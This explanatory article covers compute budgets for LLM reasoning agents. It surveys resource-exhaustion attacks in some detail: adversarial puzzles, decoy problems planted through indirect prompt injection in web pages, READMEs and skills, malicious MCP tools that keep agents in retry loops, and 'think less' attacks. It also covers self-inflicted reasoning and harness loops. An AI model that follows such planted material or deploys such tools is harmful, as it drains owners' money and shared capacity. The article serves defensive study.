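# Budgeting compute for reasoning agents when adversaries or their own loops can exhaust it

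## What a reasoning agent spends and how it can run out

A reasoning agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on a task in steps, deciding as it goes how long to think, which tools to use and when to stop. Its budget is the total computation it may use on the task, measured in tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), tool calls, time or money. Budgets are hard to set because the work has no fixed length. An agent that can work longer on a hard problem can also work far too long on an easy one, either because someone has planted misleading material in its path or because it is stuck in a loop. Resource exhaustion means using up a budget, or the capacity of a shared service, without corresponding progress on the task.

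### Reasoning models and agents

A language model produces text one token at a time, and a reasoning model generates extra tokens, called reasoning tokens, to work through a problem before it answers. It then bases its answer on both the prompt and this working. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Users of OpenAI's API can't see these tokens but pay for them at the output rate. In the guide's sample bill, the model reads 75 tokens, generates 1,024 reasoning tokens and returns a 162-token answer, so reasoning accounts for about four fifths of all the tokens.

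The customer has only indirect control over that number. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, explains that the model decides on each request whether to think and how much. A developer can set an "effort" level, which makes the model tend to think more or less but doesn't guarantee a token count. Because the length of the reasoning depends on how the model interprets its input, anyone who can influence that input can also affect the bill.

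An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. A tool call is a request from the model for an outside program to, for example, search the web, open a file or run a test. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the context (all the text the model reads at each call) and calls the model again. A coding agent fixing a bug might list the files, open two of them, edit one, run the tests, read the failure message and edit again. Nobody can know beforehand how many rounds this will take, because each test result determines whether there is another round. *TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting what agents consume, adds that the steps are linked, because whatever an early step leaves in the context makes every later call larger.

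In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software-repair tasks, four times each. For the same model on the same task, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs of one task differed by a factor of 30. Experts' ratings of how long a human would need only weakly predicted how much the agent would use. The models' own advance estimates were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use never rose above 0.39. All eight models have since had successors, which may forecast better, but these results give little support for setting a budget from the task description or by asking the agent.

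### What a request costs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give a first-order formula for what one request costs the company that runs the model:

C ≈ k × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here k is the effective cost of processing one token, including computing hardware, memory and energy. On a hard problem, the middle term can be by far the largest. The formula is approximate because it treats every token alike. The computation needed for attention, which relates each token to those before it, grows with the square of the sequence length, so a very long stretch of reasoning costs more than the formula gives.

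An agent calls a model many times during a job. The calls are stateless, meaning the model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness sends the whole context every time. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) calculates how much the model reads in total. If each turn adds t tokens, the model reads about t tokens on the first turn, 2t on the second and so on, which adds up to t × n(n+1)/2 over n turns. At 1,000 tokens a turn, the model reads 1.275 million tokens over 50 turns and 5.05 million over 100, so doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples the reading.

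Providers soften this by caching, that is, by storing context they have already processed and charging less to read it again. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, accordingly price each call in four parts:

C = p<sub>r</sub>R + p<sub>w</sub>W + p<sub>u</sub>U + p<sub>o</sub>O

An agent's cost is the sum of four token counts, each multiplied by its own price: tokens read from the cache (R), tokens written to it (W), uncached input (U) and output (O). For Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues paid $0.22 per million tokens read from the cache, $4.40 for uncached input and $22 for output. With 100,000 tokens of context, even a trivial file search costs 2.2 cents in re-reading alone, as much as a thousand tokens of output. Caching lowers the cost but doesn't change how it grows, and they often saw it rise with the square of the number of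 tool calls.

Re-reading took up to 73% of the total cost in their data, and its share rose with the length of the context. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, found that re-reading made up 59.5% of the cost and output 11.2%. The quantity to watch therefore depends on the job. Reasoning can dominate the cost of a single hard question, but most of the cost of a long coding session comes from re-reading its own history, and a limit on output tokens does little to reduce that cost. Session costs in *TraceLab* also varied widely, with a median of $0.61, an average of $9.70 and a 99th percentile of $178.

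### Who bears the cost

Under per-token pricing, the user pays for everything the agent reads and writes, including, as Bai and colleagues note, tokens used on tasks it fails. If the user instead pays a flat subscription, the price doesn't change with usage, and the provider bears nearly all the cost of an extra request.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, moved from flat pricing towards charging by use in 2026. GitHub (2026) explained that a quick chat question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that the company had absorbed much of the difference. Since June 1, each plan has included a monthly allowance of credits, which users spend according to the tokens they consume. The $10 plan includes $10 of credits, so one session of average cost in *TraceLab* would use nearly the whole month's allowance. Users who ran out could previously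 switch to a cheaper model, but GitHub removed that option. Organisations can now pay for more usage or cap their spending. Flat plans elsewhere also have limits. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were quickly using up their allowance under new limits.

### Three resources

An agent can use up the budget for its current task, the money of whoever pays for it, or the capacity of a service it shares with other people, and any one of these can run out while the others remain.

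A task that reaches its budget stops unfinished, even if its owner has money left. An agent can also use up its owner's money while every request stays within its limit. Anthropic lets developers set a hard limit on the output of each request, but an agent working with tools makes many requests, each with its own allowance, so the setting does not limit the whole job. For this reason, *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, recommends separate caps on the single call, the session and the number of turns.

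A shared service can run out of capacity even when every request stays within its limits. Liu and colleagues simulated a service that cut off every response at 32,000 tokens and received 10% of its traffic from attackers. The attackers took 64.3% of the computing time, and the service completed roughly half as much legitimate work as before. Overload can also happen without an attacker. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic, combined with an underestimate of how much computing its reasoning would need, saturated the available computers and disrupted the service.

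Protecting one resource can harm another. Capping output reduces the load on the shared service, but OpenAI warns that if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the owner pays for the input and the reasoning and may receive no visible answer. Retrying a failed step protects the task but costs the owner more money. A provider's usage limit keeps the service available to everyone but can stop one subscriber's job halfway. Lowering Claude's effort setting in the middle of a conversation should save on reasoning, but it also invalidates the cache. In Anthropic's demonstration, the system had to write 3,546 tokens to the cache again instead of re-reading them at a much lower rate.

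### Adversaries, overthinking and loops

Some waste is deliberate. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who cannot change the agent's software but can alter the documents, database records, tool results and error messages it reads. The adversary aims to run up the owner's costs, and possibly to exhaust the budget or interrupt the task. The attack can succeed even if the agent finishes the task, because the excess spending is itself the harm. Completed tasks are therefore poor evidence that nobody is attacking.

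The usual measure of such an attack is its amplification, which is how many times more compute a request uses under attack than a comparable ordinary request. The word can also mean the ratio of output length to prompt length, so published figures need careful reading. Liu and colleagues report that their attack prompts drew six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries, but they also report an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which compares output length with prompt length.

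Agents also waste compute when no one is attacking them. Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same task and found that accuracy rose a little from the runs that used the least compute to the next group, then levelled off. The runs that used more compute viewed and edited the same files repeatedly far more often. The comparison is fair because the task is constant, although some of the repeated edits may have been useful. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

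Zhang and colleagues' survey divides wasted work, whatever its cause, into two forms, based on whether the extra text still serves the original task and whether the process is still heading for a stop. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and will finish normally, but it continues after its answer has stopped improving. For example, some reasoning models produce long, redundant working for a sum as simple as 2 + 3. In "unbounded drift", the task or the normal tendency to finish no longer reliably governs what the model writes. This is typically a loop, in which the agent repeats reasoning or actions without getting any nearer to finishing.

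Length alone is not enough to distinguish overthinking from looping. Twenty thousand tokens may be reasonable for a difficult proof, while an agent that sends the same failing command five times is looping after very few. One can also turn into the other, and Zhang and colleagues then classify the episode by what mainly keeps it going. Overthinking ends by itself, so a budget helps by ending it sooner, whereas a loop may continue until something outside the agent stops it.

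### Older ideas about limited computation

Computer scientists were studying programs that must economise on thought long before language models existed, and several of their terms are still useful.

An **anytime algorithm** can stop at any moment and return an answer, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. For example, the standard method of approximating a square root gives a usable number after each round, usually closer to the true root than the last. An algorithm's performance profile is a table or curve showing the expected answer quality for each amount of computation.

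A **contract algorithm** needs its running time set in advance and schedules its work to fit. If somebody stops it early, it may have nothing useful to return. A reasoning model that hits its output cap before starting its answer has a similar problem.

**Metareasoning** is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with game playing, where a player must choose a move and also choose which sequences of moves to explore first. The paper traces the idea of using decision theory for the second choice to work by James Matheson and I. J. Good in 1968.

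The **value of computation** is how much further computation is expected to improve a decision, minus a penalty for the computation used. *Learning to select computations* (2017) takes this definition from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, along with their rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has a positive value.

An agent is boundedly optimal if its program is the best one its machine can run in a given class of environments. An interruption occurs when someone outside the agent stops it or changes its course. An agent is safely interruptible if being interrupted does not teach it to avoid or seek interruption.

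### Why a simple cap is not enough

A reasoning agent needs a hard cap on its usage, since a loop may have no other end, but the right cap is hard to choose. Honest tasks vary so much that a cap of ten times the median session cost in *TraceLab*, or $6.10, would still be below the average, and a usage meter can't distinguish a long, productive session from a stuck one. A cap that is too low stops the agent on the hard tasks people want it for. In the model that *Agentic Security* uses for the running time of testing tools, setting the cap too low loses far more than setting it too high. But a generous cap lets an attacker waste more, and the attacker may want the agent to reach the cap. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes "budget draining", in which injected instructions make an agent use up its allowance and so block legitimate work. The budget in that paper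 limits access and exposure to risk, not tokens, but an attacker can drain a token budget in the same way, so that the cap shuts the agent down. Chen and colleagues point out that attackers can also exploit the response to a failure, because repeated retries give them more chances to waste tokens, while stopping at once can throw away valid progress.

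## How adversaries exhaust a reasoning agent

Attacks that exhaust a program's compute are older than language models. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described algorithmic complexity attacks, in which an attacker sends a program the inputs it handles most slowly. One of their examples was the hash table, which stores data so that a program can normally find any item in about one step. If an attacker chooses items that all land in the same slot, the program has to search through them one by one, and a little traffic can tie up a server. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with "sponge examples", inputs that increase a network's energy use and response time. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest increase at 6,000 times, for translation services in real use.

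A reasoning agent gives such an attacker more opportunity because it decides for itself how much work each input needs. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Liu and colleagues summarise this category as excessive use of a model that leads to denial of service (making a service unusable for its legitimate users), slower service or financial loss.

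An attacker can reach the agent through requests, the material it reads, or the tools it calls. The route largely determines whose budget covers the wasted compute.

### Requests from the attacker

The simplest attacker is an ordinary user with an account. Liu and colleagues trained a model, ReasoningBomb, to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason for a very long time. They tested it on seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). In the most effective setting, prompts averaged 181 tokens, and the ten models generated an average of 18,759 tokens per prompt. MiniMax-M2 produced about 30,900 tokens, Claude 4.5 about 24,700 and GPT-5 only 6,800. The two models that don't reason before answering produced the fewest.

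The 286.7-fold ratio of output to input comes from a different setting, in which the output was slightly shorter, and is so large mainly because the prompts averaged only 60 tokens. Comparing the attack with ordinary questions gives a more useful measure of the extra compute, though the result depends on the questions. The attack used about 16 times as many tokens as short factual questions (1,158 on average), 4.4 times as many as everyday reasoning puzzles (4,268) and 1.6 times as many as problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition (11,926). The reported figure of six to seven times uses the average of the first two. Someone who sent old competition problems instead would have used up nearly two thirds as many tokens as the attack did.

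*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require access to the model's internal workings. It searches automatically for prompts that produce long replies, guided only by the length of each reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported at a security conference that the attack produced long outputs on all eight services they tried, with replies limited to 4,096 tokens. Finding an effective prompt took between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of queries, which cost them about 10 to 50 cents.

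A reasoning model often keeps re-examining a problem with missing or contradictory premises instead of reporting that it can't be solved. Wang and colleagues exploited this weakness by using an automated search to turn ordinary mathematics problems into inconsistent ones. They tested these problems on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Inducing Overthink* reports a 26.1-fold increase in output as its headline result. That figure matches a single result, the growth of DeepSeek-R1's longest response from 467 tokens to 12,206 on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek-R1's average response on MATH grew 25-fold, but the other three models' averages rose only about fourfold on the same problems, and Gemini's rose by less than a third on one set of simple word problems. Much of the effect doesn't require the paper's automated search. MATH problems that people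 had made unanswerable by hand raised DeepSeek-R1's average response from 355 tokens to 4,323, and the search roughly doubled that.

An attacker can run the compute-heavy search on a small model instead of the target. Wang and colleagues also developed problems on a small open model, Qwen3-14B, and sent them unchanged to the four larger ones. On the simple word problems, average output rose by a factor of 2.3 to 8.1.

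These attacks make the most financial sense against flat-fee services, the case Liu and colleagues assume. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $22 per million output tokens, an attacker would pay 41 cents for a response of 18,759 tokens. The attacker might still think this worthwhile to slow the service down for others. The move towards charging by use therefore discourages this route but not the other two, where the attacker spends somebody else's money.

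### Material the agent reads

Agents often read material that strangers can edit. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in such material. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into outside content instead of sending them to the model directly. A web page that the agent consults to answer a question might also contain a long calculation and a pretext for doing it. The model works through the calculation in its hidden reasoning and then answers the original question correctly. The user has little reason to suspect anything, but the owner of the application pays for the extra reasoning.

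Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of questions. The largest increases in reasoning tokens were 13-fold on FreshQA (factual questions accompanied by Wikipedia articles), 46-fold on SQuAD (questions about a short passage) and 12-fold on MuSR (puzzles that require several inferences from a story). OpenAI's o1 produced the 13-fold and 46-fold results, and its token counts explain why they differ so much:

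| Questions | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |

The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, and the second ratio is larger because the original questions needed less reasoning. The bill rises by a smaller factor than the reasoning does, because the owner also pays for the article as input. If output costs five times as much as input, as it did for Opus 5.5, the 13-fold increase on FreshQA makes the whole request about four times as expensive. On SQuAD, where the passages are short, the request becomes about 34 times as expensive.

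The answers mostly stayed correct. On FreshQA and SQuAD, o1 did at least as well under attack as before. The largest drop was Claude 3.7's on the murder mysteries in MuSR, from 80% to 66%, or about seven questions out of 50. Fitting the decoy to the surrounding article strengthened the attack. GPT-5 then used up to 27.7 times its normal reasoning on FreshQA with no loss of accuracy, although some of its answers discussed the decoy.

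A problem can use many reasoning tokens without being hard for people. Three early reasoning models averaged 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models keep going longest when they can check their own steps, because each check can lead them to go back and try again. If so, the attack exploits the same self-checking that makes reasoning useful, and better models will not necessarily resist it. Their comparison of model generations is consistent with this, as newer models used more reasoning tokens under the same kind of attack. OpenAI's o3-mini used 2,180 and the later GPT-5 about 3,600, while Claude 3.7 used 1,710 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, about 3,900.

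Kumar and colleagues also attacked coding agents by planting decoys in README files, source code and skills, which are packages of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a procedure. The paper's abstract reports a maximum increase of 17-fold in reasoning tokens, but its introduction and main results table report 12.7-fold. In the 12.7-fold case, the agent OpenCode, running the model Kimi K2.6, went from 722 to 9,175 reasoning tokens when it used a poisoned skill. Reasoning increased 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code.

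Those last two agents also wrote extra files to solve the decoy, so their reasoning tokens account for only part of the extra output. Claude Code's total output rose from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500, a larger increase than in its reasoning. All the finished programs still passed their tests.

### Tools and their replies

A decoy in a document mostly lengthens a single reply, so a cap on reply length also limits the damage. But a malicious tool can draw the agent into many replies. If each reply can contain up to M tokens and the tool keeps the agent working for n turns, the maximum output rises from M to nM tokens.

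In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack through tools connected by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software. Their altered tool makes the agent supply long, useless input over several rounds before returning the correct result. In each round before that, the tool either reports progress or asks the agent to correct its input and try again, so the extra work looks like part of the procedure. The agent could generate at most about 98,000 tokens, given limits of six calls and 16,384 tokens per reply. The six open models tested averaged between 57,000 and 90,000.

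The attack made models produce 65 to 658 times as many output tokens as normal use of the same tools. The larger figure is a ratio of output tokens, although the abstract presents it as an increase in cost. As with SQuAD, it is high in large part because normal use produced so few tokens. Mistral Large went from 87 to 57,255. In 76% to 96% of cases, the attack produced the long exchange and the model still solved the task correctly. Energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560, and an ordinary workload running on the same machines slowed by about half.

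Those tests ran in a simulator with prepared tool results. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar attack on a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, using commercial models. The increases were far smaller:

| Model | Normal cost | Highest cost under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8× |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9× |
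| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4× |

These costs use list prices with no discount for cached text, so real bills would be lower. The results differ from the simulator's mainly because OpenClaw can run programs. The models wrote short scripts to produce the useless input instead of typing it out, and none generated more than about 5,300 tokens of output. The attack still cost money because every extra round made the model reread its instructions and history. Gemini's input grew from 13,337 tokens to 218,697, about nine tenths of it cached.

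As the tool became more demanding, Gemini's costs climbed steeply, whereas DeepSeek started scripting early and its costs stayed nearly flat. Claude's most expensive run filled its context and never returned the right result. The owner still pays for such a run, even though an attacker who wants the waste to go unnoticed would count it as a failure.

Zhou's tool obstructs the agent, but *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tool that reports accurately can do similar harm. The attacker is a customer of a company whose business software includes an agent and lets customers add their own tools. The attacker adds a tool that reports whether a background job, such as updating a staff directory, has finished, then asks the agent to confirm that the job is complete before ending its work. If new updates keep arriving, the job never finishes and the agent keeps checking long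 after it has done what the task required.

The attack has little effect unless it combines the attacker's request with a continuous supply of updates. In one set of tests, the model Qwen3.8-27B made four tool calls on the original request and never used the added tool. With the attacker's request but no pending updates, it made five calls. With both the attacker's request and continuous updates, it made 40 and stopped only because it reached its limit. The attack exploits the agent's judgement about when it has finished, and no single call is wrong.

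Across 20 combinations of model and business benchmark, tool calls increased 10.3-fold on average (a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values). Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four models on these tasks, at 4.1-fold. It also had the paper's largest increase, 93.88-fold, on a different benchmark that counts requests to simulated apps. These ratios depend heavily on the limit set for each run. On one task, Qwen's calls rose from five to 200, a 40-fold increase, because the run was allowed 200 steps. Under a limit of 40 model turns, the increase on that benchmark was 10-fold. If an agent would otherwise continue indefinitely, the increase equals the limit divided by the agent's normal usage.

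### Effects on shared capacity

A few expensive requests can take a large part of a shared service. Suppose that a fraction p of requests comes from attackers and that each costs A times as much as a normal one. If a normal request costs one unit, attackers use pA units for every 1 − p units of legitimate work, so their share of the computation is:

S = pA / (pA + 1 − p)

If attackers send 10% of requests (p) and each of their requests uses 16 times as much compute as an ordinary one (A), they use 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.9), or 64%, of the total compute. They use half when p equals 1 / (A + 1), or about one request in 17 when A is 16.

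In their simulation with 10% of requests from attackers, Liu and colleagues also varied the maximum length of a response. Solving the formula for A shows how much more an attack request cost in each case:

| Maximum response | Attackers' share of computing time | Implied A |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 3.4 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 6.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 12 |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 16 |

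A lower maximum reduces A because it shortens the attacker's responses much more than the legitimate ones, which are already short. The legitimate requests in this simulation were all brief factual questions, for which the main experiment also gave a ratio of about 16. A service whose users ask harder questions would lose less to attackers. If normal requests resembled the everyday reasoning puzzles, A would be 4.4 and attackers would take about 33%. If they resembled competition mathematics, A would be 1.6 and attackers would take 15%.

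The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that all legitimate requests need the same amount of compute. It predicts that legitimate throughput will fall by 64%, the share of computing time the attackers take, but in the simulation it fell by 50%. The simulation also used only 100 requests. With 1% malicious traffic, attackers took 20.7% of computing time, which implies an A of 26, but that estimate comes from a single malicious prompt.

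### Attacks that make a model think too little

Some attackers try to make the model think less. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that many attacks, though not all, succeeded less often when o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer. If reasoning helps a model notice that something is wrong, an attacker gains by cutting it short, which the researchers call a "think less" attack.

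They also describe "nerd sniping", in which a model gets caught up in unproductive thought. Attacks were more likely to succeed in runs where the model had used an unusually large amount of compute. Long reasoning is therefore not necessarily careful, and an attack that wastes tokens may also make the model easier to manipulate.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, as long as attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each additional step gave an attacker another opportunity to attack.

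These results mean that a very low compute budget carries a security risk as well as a risk of poor answers. A monitor that flags only high consumption would miss a "think less" attack, because the attacked request uses unusually little compute.

### How realistic the tests are

In all these studies, researchers attacked their own test systems or their own accounts with commercial services. None documents a real adversary exhausting a working service in this way. The results show that the attacks are possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often anyone will attempt them.

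These attacks require different levels of access. Anyone with an account can send a long puzzle. A decoy on a web page works only if the agent retrieves that page, so the attacker has to choose a popular source or know what the target reads. Clawdrain requires the owner to install the malicious skill, though public registries make that a single command. OverServe has the most requirements, since the company must accept tools from customers and the background job must stay unfinished. Yu and colleagues simulated those unfinished updates and reported results for selected tasks.

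Many of the models are also out of date. Zhou and colleagues used open models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B, and the four main targets in *Inducing Overthink* all date from 2025. Results on newer models are mixed. Fable 5 spends more tokens on a decoy than its predecessors did, while Sonnet 5 resisted OverServe better than the other models on most business tasks. Testing on a real agent instead of a simulator seems to matter more than the model's age. It reduced the effect of a malicious tool from hundreds of times the normal output to about 3 to 15 times the normal cost.

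The results on overloaded servers are the least certain. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time, using all eight of its processors for each, whereas commercial services process many requests together. Li and colleagues report a larger effect on their own 16-processor server, where five to ten malicious requests a minute cut throughput to about 1% of normal and sometimes made the server fail completely.

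That result probably depends as much on the server as on the attack. If the limit of 4,096 tokens per reply also applied in this test, ten requests a minute would require at most 683 tokens a second. Zhou and colleagues' eight-processor server delivered 2,900 to 5,100 tokens a second to its ordinary workload. A large provider has many such machines, so an attacker would need far more than ten requests a minute to slow it noticeably. A small organisation running its own model on one server is much more vulnerable.

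## How agents exhaust themselves

Several of these attacks trigger behaviour that agents also show when nobody is attacking them. A model can repeat itself within one stretch of reasoning, an agent can repeat the same actions, and several agents can keep one another busy.

### Loops inside a chain of thought

A reasoning model sometimes repeats a passage of its chain of thought until it reaches its output cap. Earlier language models had the same problem, which faded as models and their training data improved. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggest that the problem came back with reasoning models because their training text contains so much backtracking and rechecking.

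How often a model loops depends heavily on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the next token the model rates most probable, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, sampling 20 responses per problem at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-unit sequence of text appeared at least 20 times.

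Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperatures, and small models looped most. At temperature zero, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, against 37% for a version with 32 billion. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of a larger "teacher", also looped often. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

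A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning, and they give a simple model of how it happens. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p, and otherwise goes back over old ground with probability p. Going back is easy to imitate. The correct step is hard, because the student can't tell it apart from n − 1 other plausible steps. The student's best guess is to share the probability equally among all n:

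probability of each plausible step = (1 − p) / n

probability of going back = p

At temperature zero, the student goes back whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. If p is 0.3, three plausible steps forward are enough, since each has a probability of about 0.23. The teacher would have moved forward, but the student goes back, arrives at the same point and makes the same choice again.

Raising the temperature breaks the loop, because the student will sometimes try one of the other steps. But the student still gives the correct step too little probability. With five plausible steps, it gives the correct one a probability of 0.14, compared with the teacher's 0.7. If wrong choices only waste time, the student will need about seven attempts on average, while the teacher needs 1.4. Pipis and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small model to find paths through a graph. At temperature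 1, its answers averaged 67.4 steps, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. OpenThinker3 models also stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

In another version of the graph task, the model had several equally good options and learned them almost correctly. Its small errors were persistent, so at temperature zero it kept returning to the options it slightly preferred and solved only 44% of the problems. A higher temperature raised this to about 99%, with answers no longer than the teacher's. Raising the temperature is therefore enough when the model has learned the task almost correctly, but otherwise it only partly helps.

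These explanations come from artificial tasks, though traces from real models are consistent with them. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B restated a single fact about pairs of letters until it ran out of tokens. When QwQ-32B continued the text from just before the final loop, it made progress. On another problem, the smaller model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

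### What starts a loop and what sustains it

Tests on competition mathematics may understate how often models loop. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, with 100 for each of seven tasks. The tasks are long arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method), the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. The instructions forbid skipping any step. One 7-billion-parameter model looped on 62% of LoopBench but on only two of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. Commercial models did better. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Those models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

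Duan and colleagues distinguish loops of digits from loops of statements. A digit loop can start when a calculation produces a repeating pattern, such as a long run of zeros, which fills the recent text and makes the model more likely to continue the pattern. All types of model are prone to this. Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models and usually start when the model can't solve the problem and doesn't stop. Sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait" become much more frequent. The model then rephrases the same few ideas for some time before repeating any of them word for word, so a monitoring program has some chance to catch the loop early.

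Once repetition begins, it reinforces itself. In the models that Duan and colleagues examined, attention falls mainly on the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all repetition, the model assigns increasing probability to more of it. Pipis and colleagues found that a very small share of looping examples in the training data can produce this effect. When one in a thousand training examples was a pure loop, the probability of continuing a loop rose towards 1 as the loop went on.

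The two papers disagree about model size. Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models, whereas Duan and colleagues report no significant link with either size or distillation. Their LoopBench results suggest a partial explanation:

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
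| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, statement loops became less common as the models grew, as Pipis and colleagues would predict. Digit loops didn't follow that pattern, and in Qwen3 they became more common. Two families are too few to generalize from, but these results give little reason to choose a larger model to avoid loops in long arithmetic.

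Loop rates also depend heavily on how researchers run the model. The 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen looped in 37% of its AIME responses in one study and on two of 30 problems in the other, which used different sampling settings and a different test for loops. A published loop rate is weak evidence of how often an agent will loop under other settings.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can also waste tokens without repeating itself, for example when a question lacks information needed to answer it. "Apples cost $2 each. How much does Anna pay?" omits the number of apples Anna buys. In *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, Chenrui Fan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models used two to four times as many tokens on questions with a missing premise as on answerable ones. Often the possibility of a flaw came up early in the reasoning, but the model continued anyway.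 The attack in *Inducing Overthink* exploits this weakness, but a user who forgets a detail can cause the same overthinking by accident.

A larger budget doesn't help here, because there is no answer to find. It can even make answers worse on some answerable questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned longer, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant detail. Because they built the tasks to bring out this effect, the results show that it can happen but not how often it does in ordinary work.

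### Loops in an agent's actions

The harness decides after every reply whether to call the model again. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares how 17 widely used agent frameworks (ready-made software for building a harness) make this decision. In 13 of them, the signal to stop comes from the model. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, for example, a run ends when the model returns an answer that doesn't request a tool, so a model that keeps requesting tools will keep running unless a separate limit stops it. The proportion may differ among less prominent frameworks.

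Most frameworks do offer a separate limit, such as a maximum number of turns, but developers don't always use it properly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for loops that call a model or tool and have no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. It flagged 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects:

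| Type of loop | Number found |
|---|---|
| Retrying after a failure | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 |
| Cycle in a fixed workflow | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 |
| Delegation to, or evaluation by, another agent | 5 |

Retry loops often begin with a formatting error. In the LiteRAG project, the agent asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and keeps asking until a reply parses. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, so each failure makes the next call longer and more expensive. Hou and colleagues found this kind of growth in 19 of the 68 loops.

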